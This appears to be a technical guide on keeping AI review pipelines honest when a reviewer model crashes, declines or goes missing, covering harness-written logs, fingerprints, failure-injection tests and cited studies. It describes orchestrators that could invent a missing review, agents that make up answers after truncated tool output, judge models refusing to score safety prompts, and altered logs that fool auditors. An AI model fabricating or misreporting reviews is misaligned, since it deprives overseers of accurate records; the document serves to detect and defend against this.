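Abstention is usually enough for an edit that is easy to undo, such as rewording a help page. The pipeline can merge the edit if at least one of the two remaining reviewers approves, and run the missing reviewer later. This lets more bad edits through, but the team can correct a clumsy sentence the next day. An edit needs a stricter policy if its effects can't be undone, even if the text is easy to change back. For example, a wrong command in a help page could destroy a reader's data before anyone corrects it.

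A faulty change deployed to production can reach users and do harm before the team rolls it back, but waiting may hold up other fixes queued behind the change. The combined policy suits this case because it delays only the changes on which the two available reviewers disagree. If the missing review is one the team always requires, such as the security review of the login change, the pipeline should instead use a qualified stand-in or wait.

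A stand-in that steps in every week should become a regular member of the panel or replace the unreliable member. The Government of Canada similarly advises boards that regularly need an outside adviser to change their membership to include the adviser's expertise.

Tabling is the best default for a safety evaluation, which tests whether a model does something dangerous. Suppose three judge models label a model's answers as harmful or harmless, and the developer uses the result to decide whether to release it. A wrong result could affect many people, while a delay of a few hours rarely matters. Replacing a judge also changes the measurement, so a new model may look safer than the last one only because the substitute judge is more lenient. Judges may also refuse to score the answers that matter most, as Claude did with two of six safety prompts in the Manacá evaluation.

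The evaluators only have to wait for missing verdicts that could change the conclusion. If the limit is 10 harmful answers in 1,000, and the judges have found 6 with 3 undecided, the model is within the limit whatever the remaining verdicts are. With 8 undecided, the total could reach 14, so the evaluators have to wait.

Waiting won't help if a judge refuses to score the same answers every time. The evaluators then need a declared stand-in judge, and they should run it on all the answers, not only the ones the original judge refused. They can then check whether the stand-in is more lenient by comparing the two judges on the answers both scored. To compare the new model with an earlier one, they should have the stand-in score the earlier model's answers too.

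## Detecting a substituted review

Suppose the report on the login change includes the line "Reviewer 2: accept, confidence 4. The new time limit applies to every session." If the second reviewer crashed, the orchestrator could have written the same line itself, because it had the diff and two real reviews to imitate. Reading the report more carefully won't show which of them wrote it.

Asking a language model whether an agent made up its final answer doesn't help much either. Kaynar and colleagues tried this first, and of the model's 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. They then got better results from code that checks whether the values in the answer appear in any tool's output.

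Even a full log can mislead a reader if someone has changed it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed, changed or added one entry in each of 115 records of agents' runs. The best-performing model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. In another test, a harness added a sentence the agent had never written to each of 14 records. When asked what had happened, the same model quoted the added sentence as the agent's own report every time, although it flagged all 14 records when asked whether they were faithful.

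### One entry for each review

The question is much easier to answer if the pipeline keeps an entry for every review it commissions. The harness should create the entry before the reviewer starts, so that a reviewer that never runs still leaves an unfinished one. If the second reviewer in the login example crashes, its entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the field can expose |
|---|---|---|
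| Reviewer commissioned | Reviewer 2, security | A verdict that nobody returned |
| Model that answered | None | A fallback to another model |
| Start and end | 14:02:10 to 14:09:45 | A "review" that took no time |
| Outcome | Failed: connection lost, two retries | A failure that the summary leaves out |
| Fingerprint of the material | 9f3c71 | A review of the wrong version |
| Verdict as returned | None | A verdict that a program repaired or inferred |

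The outcome takes one of four values. "Answered" means that a readable verdict arrived in time, and "declined" means that the reviewer or a safety classifier refused to judge. "Failed" covers crashes, lost connections, and empty or unreadable answers. "Late" means only that nothing had arrived by the deadline, and leaves open whether the reviewer had crashed. If the verdict arrives later, the harness adds it to the entry but doesn't count it.

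The log has to take the model's name from the provider's response, because the harness's settings show only which model it requested, and some tools record a change of model separately from the answer. Each retry or substitute needs its own log entry, linked to the entry it follows.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a text. If any character in the text is different, the fingerprint almost certainly is too. The harness should compute separate fingerprints for the change and the instructions, since reviewers may have different instructions. If a stand-in's fingerprint for the change differs from the other reviewers', the stand-in saw different material. If a reviewer's fingerprint doesn't match the final version of the change, the reviewer approved an earlier version.

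The last field holds the raw text. If repair code later turns half a rejection into "accept", anyone can compare the two.

### Who writes the record and who counts

The harness has to write these entries because an orchestrator that can invent a review can also invent an entry. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) follows the same principle in its tests, where the software logs every tool call, message and state change, and the scoring uses those logs instead of the agents' own reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping records consistent across agents.

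Code should then compare the verdicts with the list of reviewers commissioned:

```
commissioned = reviewers listed before any review starts
received = commissioned reviewers whose outcome is "answered"
missing = commissioned - received
report(count(received) + " of " + count(commissioned) + " reviews received")
```

A check for missing reviews is easy to get wrong. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of teaching slides, recommends letting code, not a model, decide when work may proceed. In its example, a program starts several agents, collects a receipt from each, and marks all their tasks complete if every receipt shows that the tests passed. If a crashed agent leaves no receipt, the remaining receipts can still pass the check. If every agent crashes, the list of receipts is empty, and most programming languages treat "all items passed" as true for an empty list. The example is simplified,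 and the function that starts the agents may raise an error in these cases. A review pipeline shouldn't rely on that, because comparing the receipts with the original list of tasks takes only one more line of code.

The same program should write the summary that people read:

> Two of three reviews arrived. Reviewer 1 approved, reviewer 3 rejected, and reviewer 2 failed after two retries. The change needs two approvals and is on hold.

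The orchestrator can add comments below this line but shouldn't be able to edit it. The comparison also reveals reviewers that never started. The judge in Transluce's study could confirm this only by reading whole transcripts.

### When the harness gets it wrong

A harness's record protects against an orchestrator that invents reviews, but not against faults in the harness itself. Dai and colleagues found such a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 records lacked calls that the model had made, because of either this fault or one other. An orchestrator that tries to start three reviewers at once sends several calls in one reply, so a harness with this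 fault could keep no record of the attempt.

Adding a digital seal doesn't solve the problem, because a seal shows only that nobody has changed the record since the harness wrote it, not that the record was true. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent text in 28 runs, and its seal passed inspection every time. They also had a language model audit the source code of 16 agent frameworks. The model found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework, and a second company's model reached the same result.

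Their solution is a second record that the harness can't edit. One program sits between the harness and the model provider and logs every request and reply, while another logs the processes that run and the files that change. The team then compares this record with the harness's own to find anything that appears in only one of them. They fixed the comparison rules in advance and tested them on 84 new runs. The rules caught 64 of 66 planted alterations. On the unaltered records, they raised no false alarms but did find SWE-agent's missing calls.

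A small team may not need all of this, since the model provider also has a record of the calls. In the same 84 runs, the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the second record exactly. If each reviewer has its own access key, the team can check that every counted verdict has a matching call under the right key. If the orchestrator writes the second reviewer's verdict itself, there is no matching call under that reviewer's key.

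*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which each outside service signs a receipt for its dealings with an agent and publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log. A reviewer run by another company could sign its verdict this way, and the orchestrator couldn't forge the signature without that company's key.

### Breaking a reviewer on purpose

A team can test how its pipeline handles a missing review by deliberately making one go missing, a technique called failure injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering, the practice of injecting failures into live systems, to Netflix's Simian Army. The team can run the test on a copy of the pipeline in which merging has no effect.

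Waiting for reviews to fail naturally would take too long. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), a study of models that debate exam questions, the program could not read 764 of 99,744 answers, or 0.77%. At that rate, a team would need about 39,000 reviews to see 300 unreadable ones.

The basic test breaks the second reviewer in four ways:

| Injected failure | Correct outcome in the record | Fault it can expose |
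|---|---|---|
| Stop the reviewer as it starts | Failed | The orchestrator writes the review, or code inserts a default |
| Hold its answer until after the deadline | Late | The pipeline merges and then ignores a late rejection |
| Return an empty answer with a success code | Failed | The program reads "no errors listed" as approval |
| Return "accept with reservations" where the format allows only "accept" or "reject" | Failed | Repair code picks a verdict |

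The report should record that two of three reviews arrived, unless the team's policy provides a named stand-in. The decision should also follow that policy.

The test should include changes on which the two real verdicts differ, because a substituted verdict can't affect the decision when they agree. Under a strict rule that needs two approvals, the pipeline should hold these changes, so if it merges one, an approval was substituted for the missing review. An invented rejection wouldn't affect the decision, but the report would list it as a third verdict.

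A truncated review is worth adding as a fifth case. Kaynar and colleagues varied only the content of a tool's reply and found that agents made up an answer in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, compared with 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a clear statement that the data was unavailable.

The team also has to confirm that each test worked. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines the validity of such tests, injects a fault only after the agent has solved the same task without one. A review team should likewise first run each change with all three reviewers working. The injected fault may also fail to occur or have no effect. In Kaynar and colleagues' main experiment, 118 of 2,100 runs never reached the fault, and 84 of the 307 truncations that did occur changed nothing.

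### How many runs are enough

If a pipeline substitutes a review with probability *p* whenever one is missing, the chance of seeing no substitutions in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 tests is 4.9%. A team that sees none in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, when *n* tests show no substitutions, the 95% upper limit on *p* is 3 divided by *n*.

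| Clean runs | Upper limit on the substitution rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single substitution in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the team would need 473 runs with only one substitution to bring it below 1%. The team shouldn't rerun a failed test until it gets a clean set.

The limit applies to the mix of failures in the test. If the team divides 300 runs equally among the four failures, 75 clean runs for each failure show only that its rate is below about 4%. Showing that each rate is below 1% takes about 1,200 runs. The runs should also use many different changes, because 300 repetitions on one change mostly measure how the orchestrator treats that change. To save money, the harness can replay stored answers for the two working reviewers and run only the orchestrator live.

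This rate applies only when a review is missing. At the failure rate assumed earlier, about 6% of changes lack a review, so a pipeline that substitutes another review in 1% of those cases would misreport about 6 changes in 10,000.

A new model or a new version of the harness can make the result out of date, so a short version of the test could run with every update. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents against faulty tools, warns that a confirmed fix covers one injected fault in one scenario and doesn't certify the agent as robust.

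### Experiments on failures that raise no error

*MAESTRO* suggests how many failures a program would miss if it looked only for errors. Its failure analysis covers three question-answering systems, run with several small models from Google and OpenAI. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to classify failures that occurred without injected faults. They labelled 75.17% of these failures silent, meaning the system returned a plausible answer that was incomplete or wrong.

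The 75% figure would be higher for a harness that checks only for errors, because the published breakdown adds up only if empty answers, another 16% of failures, count as explicit. Exceptions and timeouts made up 8.2%. However, most of the silent failures were poor answers rather than missing ones, so the figure does not estimate how often a missing review would go unnoticed.

*MAESTRO* also shows what a judge misses without the record of the run. When three other models judged runs from only the final response and the correct answer, they had trouble recognising exceptions and timeouts. For example, a system could get stuck in a review loop that kept producing the right answer without ever submitting it. A judge that saw this answer in the text might count the run as a success.

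Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested whether a verifier catches silent faults. Their orchestrator detects a failure, identifies a likely cause, tries a suitable repair and checks the result. In one experiment, they sometimes replaced a tool's correct output with a plausible wrong one. They ran each of six set-ups 1,200 times on 100 tasks.

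| Set-up | Wrong answers returned without detection | Average calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Four simpler orchestrators | 13.2–15.5% | 1.74–2.74 |
| Self-healing, no verifier | 17.6% | 1.74 |
| Self-healing, with verifier | 0.0% | 3.12 |

The zero is less impressive than it looks because Babu and Agrawal wrote the tasks, the faults and the verifier themselves, and the tools were simulated. A program carried out a fixed plan for each task, with no language model involved. The verifier also relied on the tasks' own success criteria, which the injected outputs violated by design and which a real reviewer would not have. The result shows that the orchestrator can act on a warning, but not that a verifier would notice the problem in practice.

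The two also ran a small test with a live model, again with simulated tools. All 30 runs succeeded with the verifier and 29 of 30 without it, a difference too small to mean much. Fault detection rose more clearly, from 20.0% of runs without the verifier to 46.7% with it.

### Studies that come close to removing a reviewer

No published experiment appears to have stopped one reviewer on a panel and checked whether the final report disclosed the missing review. In the closest study, *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues interfered with messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. In their basic layout, a worker gathers evidence, a verifier checks it and another agent makes the decision. The team dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted the evidence on its way to the next agent.

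Among 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% continued with no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of the evidence was missing, 26.3% when the content was corrupted, and zero when the message never arrived or missed its deadline. This suggests that a crashed reviewer is easier to detect than one that returns half a review, at least in a workflow where the next step depends on the message.

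But the zero covers only tasks that failed. In one layout, a second route took the evidence straight to the deciding agent, bypassing the verifier. On a set of website administration tasks, 94.4% to 100% of runs in that layout succeeded after the evidence handoff was lost. Zhou and colleagues reasonably count this as fault tolerance because the task got done, but in a review pipeline it would mean a change went through without one of its checks. In a smaller experiment with the same layout, every run with a fault succeeded, yet in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. A test of a review pipeline therefore has to inspect the record as well as the outcome.

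Other work tests related faults. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) describes a simulation that delays a verifier's certificates by two rounds. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists the 15 faults in MAS-FIRE, an earlier test suite for multi-agent systems. They include memory loss, invented content and floods of messages, but none of the 15 removes an agent.

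*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a test in which an agent crashes mid-task and the orchestrator is expected to catch the error and reassign the task. That is sensible for most work, but a pipeline could pass this test by giving a review to any available agent and reporting it under the original reviewer's name. For reviews, the test should also require the pipeline to report accurately who did the review.

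The missing experiment wouldn't need much new software. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can disturb agent messages, model calls and tool calls. It saves matching records of the normal and disturbed runs, but users have to compare them by hand.

### What the record cannot catch

An entry marked "answered" shows which model received which material and what verdict it returned, but not whether the model read the material carefully. A reviewer that approves everything within two seconds will have every entry marked "answered", although the start and end times may raise suspicion. To judge how carefully a reviewer reads, the team still has to check which files it opened and test it on changes with known faults.

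A record is also useless if nothing acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In most, the log already contained evidence that should have stopped the run, but no agent used it. In about a third of the runs, agents noticed a problem but never removed the faulty work. The program that counts verdicts therefore needs to be able to block a merge.

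A verifier can also go missing. The full monitoring system that Kaynar and colleagues built reduced made-up answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. But it started only after an error appeared, and truncated data produces no error. Among the 324 runs with truncated data, it never acted in 224, and made-up answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A pipeline should list its verifier among the commissioned reviewers and report when it doesn't respond. The final count can be a short program that must run and succeed before any change is merged.

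The log itself can fail without any drop in performance to alert the team. When Babu and Agrawal switched off their orchestrator's records, it completed 99.3% of tasks, the same as before. The harness should therefore not count a verdict that has no log entry.

Logging also takes space and time. In Dai and colleagues' later runs, the second record had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. Their version took 2.78 times as much space because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. *MAESTRO* warns that detailed monitoring may slow a system down but doesn't measure by how much. The basic review record is far smaller, with a few lines and one verdict per reviewer. Storing a fingerprint instead of the reviewed code saves space and keeps private code out of the log, but the team must keep the code elsewhere to rerun a review.

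Outsiders may not have access to the record. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research, some of which review their own papers. Of these systems, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. For the rest, readers have to take the developers' word that every listed review took place.
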